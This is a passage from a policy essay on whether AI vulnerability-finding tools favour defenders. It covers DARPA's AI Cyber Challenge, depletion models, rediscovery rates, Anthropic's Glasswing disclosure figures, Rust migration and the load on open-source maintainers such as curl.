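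The price of this work has also changed since 2025. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published in November 2026, reports that one automated run confirmed 948 flaws in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system and generated patches for them for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw. Like DARPA's $152, that figure leaves out the cost of developing the technology. The contest's results show what AI could do in mid-2025, and a public program starting today would begin with much more capable AI.

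### After the prizes

The published systems were hard for others to use at first. *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined all seven and found that most still depended on the contest's cloud setup, which the organizers had shut down. The winning system needed more than 20 rented machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Each team had also built its own version of the same basic services, and nobody could combine the best patching component from one system with the best search component from another. Four teams later released versions or instructions for running their systems locally, and Trail of Bits says its system runs on a laptop.

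Chin and colleagues, who include members of the winning team, built a common platform that runs such systems on ordinary machines and enforces a spending limit. They moved the winning system onto it and found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them serious, in eight projects. The Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now hosts this platform and FuzzingBrain's system. DARPA's condition that the teams publish their code made this possible, but the code needed months of further work before it was useful to others.

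DARPA and ARPA-H also added $1.4 million in prizes for the finalists to apply their systems to important software. Each team could earn up to $200,000, and no more than $10,000 per project. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026, when the program ended, the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite. DARPA paid out $830,000, an average of $10,000 per flaw, and $570,000 went unspent.

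The teams have kept looking for flaws since then. FuzzingBrain lists 62 flaws in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. According to Woeste, Team Atlanta found 25 in 16 projects, with nine fixed and eight more confirmed. Some of these may also be among the 83, so the counts can't be added. These findings are better evidence of the program's value than the contest scores, because the flaws were real and maintainers accepted many of the reports.

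Infrastructure operators have been much slower to take up the tools. The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* reported that the extra prizes were for teams that had deployed their technology in critical infrastructure projects, but the money seems to have gone mostly to work on widely used software, which benefits operators only indirectly. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" infrastructure organizations. Some operators didn't understand how the systems would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were enough, and some were interested but couldn't get permission.

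The best result with operators came from Trail of Bits, which works with the Department of Health and Human Services to find flaws in medical devices. The company had to build an entirely new system for this because the contest systems needed source code, and device makers usually supply only the finished machine code. So even the program's clearest success in health care used the team's experience more than the software DARPA had paid for.

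### What a test without attackers can show

Nobody in the contest spent anything on attack, so it could not measure the offense-defense balance directly. The results can still serve as inputs to Garfinkel and Dafoe's model. Suppose defenders find and repair flaws as well as the seven systems did together, and every patch reaches users immediately. The number of flaws left for attackers then depends on how good the attackers' tools are:

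| Attackers' tools | Usable flaws left for attackers, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Find 10% of flaws | 3 |
| Find 86%, with discoveries unrelated to the defenders' | 27 |
| Find exactly the same 86% as the defenders | 17 |

Without such tools on either side, when each finds 10 percent, the attackers have 9. Tools as good as the contest's systems help defenders a great deal if only defenders have them, but leave defenders worse off than before if attackers have equally good ones. To get back below 9 in the middle row, defenders would have to repair about 90 percent of all flaws, compared with the 68 percent the systems repaired. DARPA made the teams publish their systems, so attackers can use them too.

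The assumption that patches arrive immediately is also optimistic, because the contest did not cover what happens after a system submits a patch. In the invented example, a system that sent the two volunteers a correct patch with the report might have saved them most of the time they took to release one. The hospital would still have waited just as long after the release, which fits Lohn and Jackson's finding that faster patch writing alone helps little.

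The results on recent code changes are more encouraging. The systems were strong at checking these changes for flaws, and Chauvin's long-run optimism depends on developers running such checks before release. But 27 of the contest's 32 changes contained a planted flaw, while most changes in ordinary projects contain no flaw. A project that checked every change would pay for many searches that find nothing, and the contest did not measure that cost.

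## Whether the supply of flaws can be run down

The AI Cyber Challenge used a fixed number of planted flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe's model also assumed a fixed number. In real software, the number rises when programmers write new code and falls when someone repairs a flaw.

Suppose a large program starts with 100 unknown flaws. Each year searchers find and fix a constant share h of those that remain, and programmers add n new ones:

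stock next year = (1 − h) × stock this year + n

The stock of flaws eventually settles at n / h, whatever its starting size. At that point, developers repair as many flaws each year as they introduce, so users have n patches to install each year.

| Share fixed each year | New flaws each year | Stock after 5 years | Long-run stock | Patches a year in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 66 | 50 | 10 |
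| 40% | 10 | 31 | 25 | 10 |
| 20% | 5 | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| 40% | 20 | 54 | 50 | 20 |

Doubling the search and halving the new flaws lead to the same long-run stock. Doubling the search gets there sooner, but users still have ten patches to install every year, and attackers can learn from each one where the old flaw was. In the last row, AI doubles both the search and the flow of new flaws, so the stock ends up where it would have been without AI, but users have twice as many patches to install.

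The table also assumes that searchers remove a noticeable share of the flaws each year. If there are so many flaws that searchers barely reduce the total, the pro-defender argument fails even if programmers add no new ones.

### Rescorla's case against looking

Eric Rescorla made that objection about two decades ago in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which compared two ways a flaw can come to light. If a well-meaning researcher finds it first, the vendor publishes a fix, and attackers then exploit machines whose owners haven't installed it. He called the cost of those attacks C_pub. If an attacker finds it first, the attacks that happen before anyone notices add a further cost, C_priv.

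A researcher who finds a flaw and keeps quiet does harm only if somebody else finds it later. With p as the chance of that, disclosure lowers the expected cost of attacks only if:

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If losses are measured in days of exposure, this is the same condition as q > L / (Z + L), the test for whether a search helps when patches arrive late. A fix hinders an attacker only if the attacker already knew of the flaw or would have found it.

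The chance p also depends on the size of the stock. Rescorla assumed that people find flaws in random order, so p can't be higher than the share of all flaws that anyone ever finds. If a program has 10,000 flaws and people will find 200 of them during its lifetime, p is at most 2 percent. A nearly unlimited supply therefore weakens the case for searching, because each fix hardly reduces the stock and is unlikely to deprive an attacker of a flaw.

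Rescorla looked for signs of depletion in a public database of flaws. He counted the flaws found each quarter in four operating system releases, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and none showed a clear decline. He then grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, and of the four years he tested, only 1999 showed a clear downward trend. He also fitted a curve to all 1,391 flaws pooled together, though he warned that pooling would exaggerate depletion. The curve implied that half the flaws in a program would be found in about 2.8 years, a figure he gives elsewhere as 2.5 and 3.5 years. The most severe flaws seemed to run out a little more slowly.

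He concluded that the data could not show that finding flaws was worth the effort, and suggested moving some of that effort into recovery and faster patching. He also said his data was in poor shape, and he exempted research into new kinds of flaw and automatic discovery.

Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, answered with better data. The database often had the wrong date for when a flaw entered a program, so he traced the age of each flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security work. Two of the models he tried fit the data, and both indicated that the number of remaining flaws was falling. *Milk or Wine*, a larger study he published with Stuart Schechter a year later, found that depletion started later and went more slowly than he had first estimated. Reports of flaws in OpenBSD's oldest code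 were still falling, but the median flaw there had lasted at least 2.6 years.

That is close to Rescorla's best case, so the two sides were closer than their conclusions suggest. Careful searching by skilled people does seem to have reduced the number of flaws in a fixed body of code over a period of years.

### How often two people find the same flaw

Moore and colleagues modeled government stockpiles using an 8 percent rediscovery rate from Ozment, who counted how often Microsoft credited more than one finder for the same flaw. Two larger studies followed in 2017.

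Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted duplicate reports among more than 2,600 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL. A second person had reported the same flaw in 12.7 percent of cases, ranging from 10.8 percent for Chrome to 21.9 percent for Android. For both Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of the duplicates arrived within a month of the first report. These are revised figures. Herr and Schneier (2017), in *What You See Is What You Get*, acknowledged two mistakes soon after the first version appeared. Some of the original duplicates had come from Google's own testing software or from one person reporting twice, and the corrected rates for Chrome and Firefox are about three points lower.

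The other study, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, looked at the attackers' side. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organization RAND examined more than 200 exploits that a private group had kept for its own use. The flaws behind them lasted an average of 6.9 years between private discovery and public disclosure, according to a press release quoted by the security company Flashpoint. RAND also estimated that a year of searching by everyone else uncovers about 5.7 percent of such a stockpile, or about one flaw in 18.

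Neither rate is quite the p in Rescorla's formula. Duplicate reports show how often honest researchers find the same flaw, but not how often attackers find it too. The count also mostly stops once a vendor ships a fix, so it misses people who would have found the flaw later. RAND's figure does involve a secret stockpile, but a group that keeps exploits for years probably chooses flaws that are hard for others to find. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already found one of five serious flaws in the NSA's leaked collection, but they warn against reading much into a sample that small.

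Whether rates like these justify a search depends on the other two quantities in the formula. The table gives the smallest chance of rediscovery at which finding a flaw helps defenders on balance. It uses the same two patching speeds as the earlier one-year calculation and adds shorter and longer periods of secret use.

| Time attackers could use the flaw in secret | Owners take 144 days to patch | Owners take 29 days to patch |
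|---|---|---|
| One month | 83% | 49% |
| One year | 28% | 7% |
| 6.9 years | 5% | 1% |

Rescorla thought secret exploitation lasted about a month. If so, his conclusion holds, because no published rate comes near the 83 percent needed, or even 49 percent. If it lasts 6.9 years, RAND's figure, almost any rate is high enough. For most flaws the duration is probably somewhere in between, because a criminal gang that attacks many victims gets noticed much sooner than a spy agency that picks a few. In the middle row, the rates from 2017 are too low if patching is slow and mostly high enough if it is fast. So money spent on faster patching also makes searching for flaws more worthwhile.

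AI may be pushing the rate up. The duplicate reports that Linus Torvalds blamed on shared AI tools are also a problem for curl, its lead developer writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026). Some researchers have stopped giving vendors time to prepare a fix. They think the usual 90-day wait may not suit discovery at this speed, according to *There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), from Cisco's threat research unit Talos. They also claim that any AI can find what one AI has found, as summarized in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026).

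If that were literally true, p would be close to 1 and nearly every fix would take a flaw away from attackers. But the duplicate reports curl receives come from people using public tools on a famous project. Nobody has published a comparable rate for flaws that attackers hold in secret, and a well-funded agency may use different models or search code that defenders have neglected.

### What AI scans have turned up

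In early 2026, Mozilla's engineers scanned Firefox with an Anthropic model and fixed 22 security flaws in version 148. Two versions later, they used an early version of Mythos Preview and fixed 271. Schneier's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) called this an extraordinary number. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partner organizations found more than ten thousand serious flaws in roughly a month, and that several partners found them more than ten times faster than before.

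Public counts of flaws have risen too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) covers January 2025 to August 2026. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August, according to Markovic's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Talos put the one-year increase at 105 percent. In October, VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, was preparing research on the same trend. EconoTimes' *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders’ Patch Window* (2026), citing Reuters, said the research would show that discoveries had doubled from a year earlier.

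Microsoft's monthly releases show the change most sharply. They averaged about 100 flaws before June 2026, then had 975 in September and 1,415 in October.

More discoveries would be good news for defenders if they were depleting the supply of flaws, but better tools would also find more flaws if the supply were enormous. Disclosure counts can't distinguish the two cases. Repeated searches of the same code give better evidence, and the most heavily searched code is the Linux kernel. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) describes a talk by Yan Shoshitaishvili of Arizona State University, whose students had found about 300 flaws in the kernel with older AI models. Mythos Preview had reportedly found 479. The students then reorganized how their models worked and found about 600, and after further training on known flaws they found roughly 1,000. OpenAI's run in November confirmed 948.

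None of this looks like a supply running out. It doesn't prove the supply is bottomless either, because the later scans may have found many of the same flaws as the earlier ones. What matters is the overlap. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same estimate works for flaws:

total ≈ (found by the first scan × found by the second) / found by both

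Suppose one scan finds 479 flaws, a second finds 600, and 400 appear in both. The estimated total is about 720, so most of the supply is already known. If only 100 appear in both, the estimate is nearly 2,900. These estimates will be too low if both tools tend to find the same easy flaws, which is likely when the tools are similar. A government could cheaply fund publishing the overlap between independent scans of important projects, which would test Chauvin's guess that AI has found 70 to 80 percent of the severe flaws in the code it searched.

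The kernel figures don't test his guess directly, since they mix severe flaws with minor ones. Stenberg's experience with curl is less encouraging for that guess. Curl is among the most closely examined programs in the world, yet Stenberg wrote in his October slides that the rate of reports wasn't slowing.

Talos expects discoveries to peak anyway, and cites format string flaws as a precedent. Researchers identified this kind of mistake in 2000. Discoveries climbed until 2005, then fell as people cleared the existing cases and learned to avoid new ones. According to Talos, AI models are finding known kinds of flaws in decades of old code and have not uncovered a new kind. Talos reasons that this backlog is finite and that developers can check new code with the same models. The analogy is reasonable, but format string flaws were one narrow and fairly recognizable mistake. AI is finding many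 kinds at once, and models keep getting better at it, so the peak could be a long way off.

### How much attackers need

Even a much smaller stock of flaws may not hinder attackers, because they use so few of them. Google observed attacks on only 0.23 percent of the flaws disclosed in 2026. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports an earlier VulnCheck figure of about 1 percent for flaws that AI had discovered. Attackers had used three of Microsoft's 975 September flaws when the fixes came out. Talos explains that attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets, and they use the same ones against many organizations.

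Additions to the KEV catalog rose 37 percent in the year when disclosures doubled. This is somewhat reassuring, because attacks have not grown as fast as disclosures. It also means that halving the total stock of flaws might change little unless the repairs include the few that attackers want.

There is some evidence that AI finds more serious flaws than other methods do. Google judged that half of the flaws AI had probably discovered would let an attacker run programs remotely on the victim's machine, compared with 26 percent of other flaws. It rated 39 percent of the AI-found flaws as low risk, against 69 percent of the others. Google's researchers attribute much of the difference to security teams aiming the tools at sensitive parts of important systems. But Stenberg told Reuters that flaws found by AI can be unusual and hard to exploit. Curl has been through so many audits that its remaining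 flaws may well be more unusual than most.

A case from February illustrates Rescorla's problem. An AI research agent discovered a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Google saw a group of attackers using it within four days of publication, and five more groups within a week. The search may still have been worthwhile if attackers would otherwise have found the flaw and used it quietly. But Google counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months, more than the 127 in all of 2025, and thinks most of this year's growth comes from n-days, which attackers may now be analyzing with AI.

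A flaw that has been found remains part of the supply until someone fixes it. By late May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

### Flaws in code that AI writes

AI now writes a great deal of new software, so the number of new flaws depends increasingly on how many mistakes it makes. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) was an early test of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in 89 programming situations where a security mistake was easy to make. About 40 percent of the 1,689 programs it produced were vulnerable. Three years later, the security company Veracode gave 80 coding tasks to more than 100 models, which wrote insecure code in 45 percent of the tests. Newer and larger models wrote code that worked more often, but it was hardly any safer.

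These rates are too high to apply to ordinary software. The researchers picked situations with a known trap, which a typical page of code doesn't contain. The tests also mostly left out the reviews that a careful company would do before release, and 2026 models are much more capable than those Veracode tested.

Comparisons with people are more useful, but there are few of them. In *Lost at C* (2023), Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues had 58 students write a small program in C, some with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant introduced serious security mistakes at a rate no more than 10 percent higher than the others. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) used different tasks and found that participants with an assistant wrote less secure answers on most of them and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

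Even if AI made no more mistakes per line than people do, the inflow of new flaws would grow, because AI writes so many more lines. A company that ships three times as much code with the same rate of flaws ships three times as many flaws. To keep the number level, it would have to catch two-thirds of the flaws it would previously have missed before release. The models that write the code may be able to do that, since they are also the best available tools for checking it. But this depends on companies paying for the check every time, and small firms that use AI to write software they could not have written themselves seem the least likely to do so.

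### Languages that rule out a class of flaw

Another way to reduce the inflow is to make some mistakes impossible. In the older languages C and C++, a program can read or write outside the memory set aside for it, or keep using memory after giving it back. These mistakes have caused about 70 percent of the flaws that Microsoft fixes in its products and a similar share of the serious flaws in Chrome. Memory-safe languages such as Java, Python and Rust prevent almost all such mistakes. Rust is the usual replacement for C because it does most of its checking before the program runs, so the finished program is about as fast.

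Google's Android provides the longest record of a large project switching to memory-safe languages. Google mostly left the old code alone and wrote more and more of its new code in these languages. Memory flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Their share of all Android flaws fell from 76 percent in 2019 to 24 percent in 2024, and was below 20 percent by 2025.

Vander Stoep and Rebert (2024), in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source*, explain why this worked while most of Android was still in unsafe languages. Most flaws are in new code. By their estimate, five-year-old code has 3.4 to 7.4 times fewer flaws per line than new code, because people have had time to find them. Once Google stopped adding memory mistakes, the stock of old ones shrank by itself, as in the third row of the first table.

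A year later, Vander Stoep compared the languages directly in *Rust in Android*. Google had written about five million lines of Rust for Android and found one potential memory flaw, which it fixed before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with roughly 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. The comparison favors Rust somewhat, because people have had many more years to search the older code, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Google's programmers also had to withdraw Rust changes about a quarter as often as C and C++ changes, which matters to any company that assumes safety will slow it down.

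The scans of 2026 weaken one part of this account. Google measured the age of flaws by when people found them, so old code may have looked clean partly because nobody was still reading it. Rescorla had the same concern about his own data, since researchers lose interest in older programs. AI tools still search old code, and Talos traces most of the current surge to it.

### Paying to translate the old code

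If old code still holds many flaws, avoiding new ones is too slow, and somebody has to rewrite the existing code. Doing this by hand would take an enormous amount of skilled work. In July 2024 DARPA announced a program to automate it, called TRACTOR, for Translating All C to Rust. The agency wants tools whose output matches the quality and style of a skilled Rust programmer's code. This is harder than translation alone, which an older tool, C2Rust, already automates. C2Rust's output switches off many of Rust's checks, so the program keeps working but its mistakes remain.

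*The Great Refactor* (2025), by Herbie Bradley and Girish Sastry for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes that the government put $100 million into a nonprofit. The nonprofit would use AI to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code into Rust before 2030.

That works out to a dollar a line. At Android's historical rate of memory flaws, the code would contain 100,000 of them, and removing each would cost $1,000. At the rate in the best of Google's five-year-old code, removing each would cost about $7,400. OpenAI spent about $1,270 for each kernel flaw it confirmed and patched, so the two approaches cost similar amounts in theory. Translation doesn't require anyone to find the flaws first, and users would install one large update instead of hundreds of small ones. However, the dollar a line is a target, and no project has yet shown it can translate code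 that cheaply and have maintainers accept the result.

The most serious objection is that translation can introduce errors. A translated library has to behave exactly like the original, including in odd cases that other programs have come to rely on. The faulty AI patches for DARPA's contest flaws passed every automatic check, and a translation has more room for such mistakes because it changes every line instead of a few. Testers can catch many differences by running the old and new versions on millions of the same inputs and comparing the results, but they can't cover inputs that nobody thought to try. A translation could remove a hundred memory flaws but add a few mistakes of other kinds.

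Rust also does nothing about flaws unrelated to memory. The log4j flaw of 2021 was in software written in Java, which is memory-safe. As memory flaws become rarer, attackers can turn to weaknesses in a program's logic or passwords, which is still an improvement if those attacks cost more.

The volunteers who maintain a C library may not know Rust, and they can't maintain a translation they can't read. The Great Refactor would therefore have to pay for people as well as AI.

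Old devices are another problem because Rust's tools don't support every kind of processor that C's do. When a popular Python encryption library started requiring Rust in 2021, some users of older hardware could no longer install new versions. The safe Rust version of the file-opening library might not run on a hospital's ten-year-old infusion pump, and if the two volunteers stopped maintaining the C version, the pump would be less secure than before.

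## Whether maintainers can turn reports into fixes

Volunteers are often responsible for fixing flaws in open-source software. Project Glasswing provides the most detailed public record of the steps between finding a flaw and releasing a patch. Its selected partners searched their own software and published few details, but Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and has published totals for each step.

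### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

A candidate is a suspected flaw that nobody has checked yet. On May 22, 2026, Anthropic published these figures for its open-source scan:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 |
| Candidates that the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Candidates in that group that people had checked | 1,752 |
| Checked candidates that were real flaws | 1,587 |
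| Real flaws that the checkers also rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 |

Six independent security firms did almost all the checking. They reproduced each flaw, reassessed its severity, looked for an existing fix and wrote a detailed report for the maintainers. They rejected only about 9 percent of the candidates as false positives, but they downgraded 493 real ones to medium or low severity.

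The numbers fall most sharply at the checking and patching steps. People had checked 28 percent of the serious candidates, and maintainers had patched 14 percent of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Those 530 include 175 that nobody had checked, because some maintainers asked for the model's findings directly. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed serious flaws.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches. Most maintainers were still early in the 90-day period before publication. Some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic had not counted those patches. Finally, its reports were adding to "an already-overloaded security ecosystem." Several maintainers had asked the company to slow down.

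Later counts make it possible to test the first reason. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, audited the figures in September for VulnCheck. The latest totals come from the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated on November 2. These figures cover all severities:

| | May 22 | Late August to early September | November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
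| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,560 | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

The gap between reports and patches can no longer be explained by how recent the reports are, because the 90-day period for all 1,596 reports sent by May 22 ended in August. Even if all 629 patches in November had been for those reports, about 60 percent of the reports would still have had no known fix. The true share may be lower, because Anthropic later removed many reports from its totals as duplicates. But in mid-November, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) confirmed that some serious flaws had passed the deadline without being published, and gave their maintainers another 30 days.

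Anthropic says its human review limits how fast it can report vulnerabilities, and the review counts support this. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), outside firms had reviewed 5,008 candidates by August 26 and 6,376 by November 2. That is an increase of about 20 a day, while the list of candidates grew by about 11,800 over the same period. At that pace, the firms would need more than four years to review the rest. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (2026) had estimated about 2.4 years for the whole list.

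Reports that pass review then wait for maintainers to fix them. Between the last two columns of the table, Anthropic sent about 2,500 more reports and maintainers released about 200 more patches, or one patch for every 12 reports. Many of those reports were only a few weeks old, so this ratio should improve. But maintainers had replied to 3,635 reports by November and patched no more than 17 percent of them. If Anthropic doubled its reviewers and nothing else changed, most of the extra reports would also wait for maintainers.

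### The argument over the numbers

VulnCheck reads the same data much more harshly in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings and calls the result "a staggering failure." That is about 0.6 percent, but most of those findings had never reached a maintainer, so nobody could have fixed them. Of the 5,087 reported flaws, the ledger shows 4 percent fixed and the dashboard shows 12 percent.

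The mismatch between Anthropic's ledger and its dashboard is harder to settle. The ledger lists digital fingerprints, which let Anthropic prove later that it knew of a flaw on a certain date without revealing the flaw. In September, Garrity found 202 fixed flaws in the ledger and 421 on the dashboard, and he suspected that Anthropic had used AI to compile the ledger and had not reviewed it enough. In *Glasswing*, written for a German website about AI, Cornelißen (2026) compares both sources with VulnCheck's November figures and points out that the dashboard counts every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report.

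VulnCheck's own research suggests that 217 is too low. The company has traced 442 published CVE entries to Anthropic, twice the ledger's count, and a published entry usually comes with a fix. But outsiders can't confirm the dashboard's 629 either, because Anthropic withholds each project's name until the disclosure period ends.

VulnCheck also misreads the duplicates in the ledger. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matched another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck counted about 1,650 duplicates in November, up from two in September, and took the rise as proof that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic delayed reporting them. The rise shows that Anthropic sorted its findings poorly. It is little evidence of rediscovery by others, though Garrity did find 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

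His criticism of the accuracy figure is stronger. Anthropic reports that 94.2 percent of reviewed candidates were real. This covers only the 17 percent of candidates that outside firms reviewed, and it counts flaws that had already been reported or that the maintainer will probably never fix. Anthropic itself recommends the number of patches as the more reliable measure. Both companies also have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model.

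The model's severity ratings are too high. Among findings that both had rated, the model rated 91.5 percent high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3 percent, so maintainers agreed with at most 56 percent of the model's serious ratings. Outside firms confirmed a similar share, 62 percent, in May. Their agreement matters because maintainers might have a motive to play down flaws in their own code, and the firms don't. Maintainers who trusted the model's ratings would put many minor flaws ahead of serious ones from other sources.

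### A real bug that is not a vulnerability

The curl maintainers have published more than most about what it is like to receive these reports. Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) describes the first result in May, when the scan reported five "confirmed" flaws. After hours of checking, curl's team found that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a low-severity vulnerability.

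Later reports fared a little better. VulnCheck says that curl had published 34 reports from a newer Anthropic service, of which its maintainers had confirmed six as low-severity vulnerabilities, decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, and not yet assessed the other nine. Cornelißen notes that these figures come from a LinkedIn post by Stenberg. The figures probably understate the value of the reports, because curl publishes minor ones and keeps those that look serious private.

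That service, OSS Scanner, sends the model's findings without human review to volunteers' projects whose maintainers sign up. Anthropic tested an early version on 48 projects before the launch. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* that professional testers assessed 97 serious findings. They judged that 85 met Anthropic's standard for reporting, 11 were real but already known, and one was wrong.

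One wrong finding in 97 and 19 rejections in 34 can both be accurate, because testers and maintainers check different things. Testers check whether the program misbehaves as the report describes. Maintainers also check whether anyone could cause that misbehavior in normal use, and whether the project promised safety in that situation. A report can therefore describe real misbehavior and still be rejected, and maintainers do the work of finding out. Curl is also an unusually hard case because it has been audited so many times.

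Other maintainers think highly of the reports. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on a widely used encryption library, told Pogorelec that they were "as good and sometimes better than what we get from people." He especially valued reports with a working demonstration, because an engineer can check the claim right away. OSS Scanner also lets maintainers tell the model which inputs to distrust and how to rate severity, which may prevent some of the errors curl's maintainers complained about.

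### Companies that fix their own code

Repairs go much faster when the people who receive the report own the software and have paid staff. In May, Anthropic released a tool that lets companies scan their own code and generates fixes. Within three weeks, companies had used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws, or about 100 a day. The dashboard's total for open-source projects grew by about three patches a day between May and November.

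The comparison is rough, since Anthropic didn't say how many flaws those companies had found or how serious they were, but its explanation for the gap is persuasive. A company that repairs its own code doesn't have to convince a stranger that the flaw exists, and it can assign an engineer the same day. It also knows how it uses the code, so it can quickly tell whether a bug matters. Anthropic is itself an example, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports the company's count for its own systems.

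Firefox's record suggests that staff matter more than who owns the code. Firefox is open source, but Mozilla employs engineers to work on it, and they fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, according to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026). That is two-thirds as many as the dashboard counted for Anthropic's 680 open-source projects in the entire period up to November. Mozilla also had a head start because it was working directly with Anthropic.

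### How the load has grown

In September 2025, curl received three or four security reports a week. Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025) explains how curl's seven-person security team handled them. Somebody usually replied within an hour. Several members then tried to reproduce the problem, questioned the reporter and agreed on a severity, which took from hours to days. Only a small fraction of reports turned out to be vulnerabilities.

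Thirteen months later, curl received about ten new reports a day for a week, roughly twenty times the old rate. Suppose each report took three hours of the team's time in total. Reports at the old rate would take one person a day and a half each week, but that week's 70 reports would take more than five people working full-time.

Maintainers first struggled with what they call "AI slop", text that looks like a security report but describes a problem that doesn't exist. According to Poireault, curl stopped paying rewards for reports in January 2026 because of it. Christopher Robinson, the chief security architect at OpenSSF, told him that the problem changed in the spring, when better models began producing many real findings. OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to about 70.

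Better reports can take longer to handle than bad ones. A volunteer received security reports by email for QEMU, a program that runs one computer system inside another, until this became unsustainable. Bennée (2026) writes in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* that one account filed 120 seemingly valid reports within a few minutes. Another report was nearly 4,000 words long, and after spending some time on it he still couldn't tell whether the problem was critical. A reader can dismiss obvious nonsense in a minute, but a long, plausible report needs an expert, and a project that ignores it risks missing a real flaw.

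Each confirmed flaw then creates more work. Curl's October release fixed 24 vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's October 16 newsletter, the team had cut its usual eight-week release cycle to six weeks, and he also prepared safe versions of three older releases for people who can't upgrade, which took 55 patches. Within days, the team had confirmed five more flaws, and by his October 24 newsletter the number had reached thirteen.

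Maintainers may leave before their workload falls. One member of curl's security team stepped down in October. The maintainers of Mbed TLS, an encryption library that curl can use, have announced that they will stop work on it in April 2027. Stenberg doesn't link that decision to AI reports, but he doubts a skilled new team will appear by spring, and curl may have to drop support for the library.

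### Changing the rules

Projects have started to protect themselves with rules that cost nothing. Since October 26, curl has asked people to file low- and medium-severity reports in public. Stenberg's *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) calls this part of a "survival strategy." More than 90 percent of recent reports had been below high severity, so the team now has to handle few reports in private. Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) invites anyone to comment on whether a report describes a vulnerability and how serious it is. Public reports should also reduce duplicates, because researchers can see what others have already sent.

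Attackers can also read the reports before a fix exists. Curl's team accepts that risk for minor flaws, and it seems small as long as the severity ratings are right. The team has also limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time, because more people are submitting AI-written changes that they don't seem to understand.

Anthropic plans to shorten the time before it publishes the flaws it reports, which could make maintainers' work harder. For flaws reported from January 1, 2027, the period will fall from 90 days to 30 for high and critical flaws and to 45 for the rest. Anthropic argues that the 90-day period was based on the assumption that a flaw would stay private for months, that it now sees other people rediscover flaws more often, and that AI can help write the fixes.

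The company admits this may put more pressure on maintainers. It promises to include a patch or workaround where it can, and to agree on a pace with maintainers before sending a project many reports. Unreviewed findings from OSS Scanner are exempt, and flaws that take longer to fix, such as those in critical infrastructure, can get more time.

Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, which would fit within 30 days. But that average presumably covers only patched flaws, and most of the reported ones had no patch. Publication did speed up the software vendors that Arora and colleagues studied, but companies can move staff to an urgent job, which a project with two volunteers can't do. If a flaw is still unpatched on day 30, publication gives attackers the details while users have nothing to install. The shorter period therefore helps defenders only where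 Anthropic's patches or outside funding speed up the repair.

### Filtering and pooling

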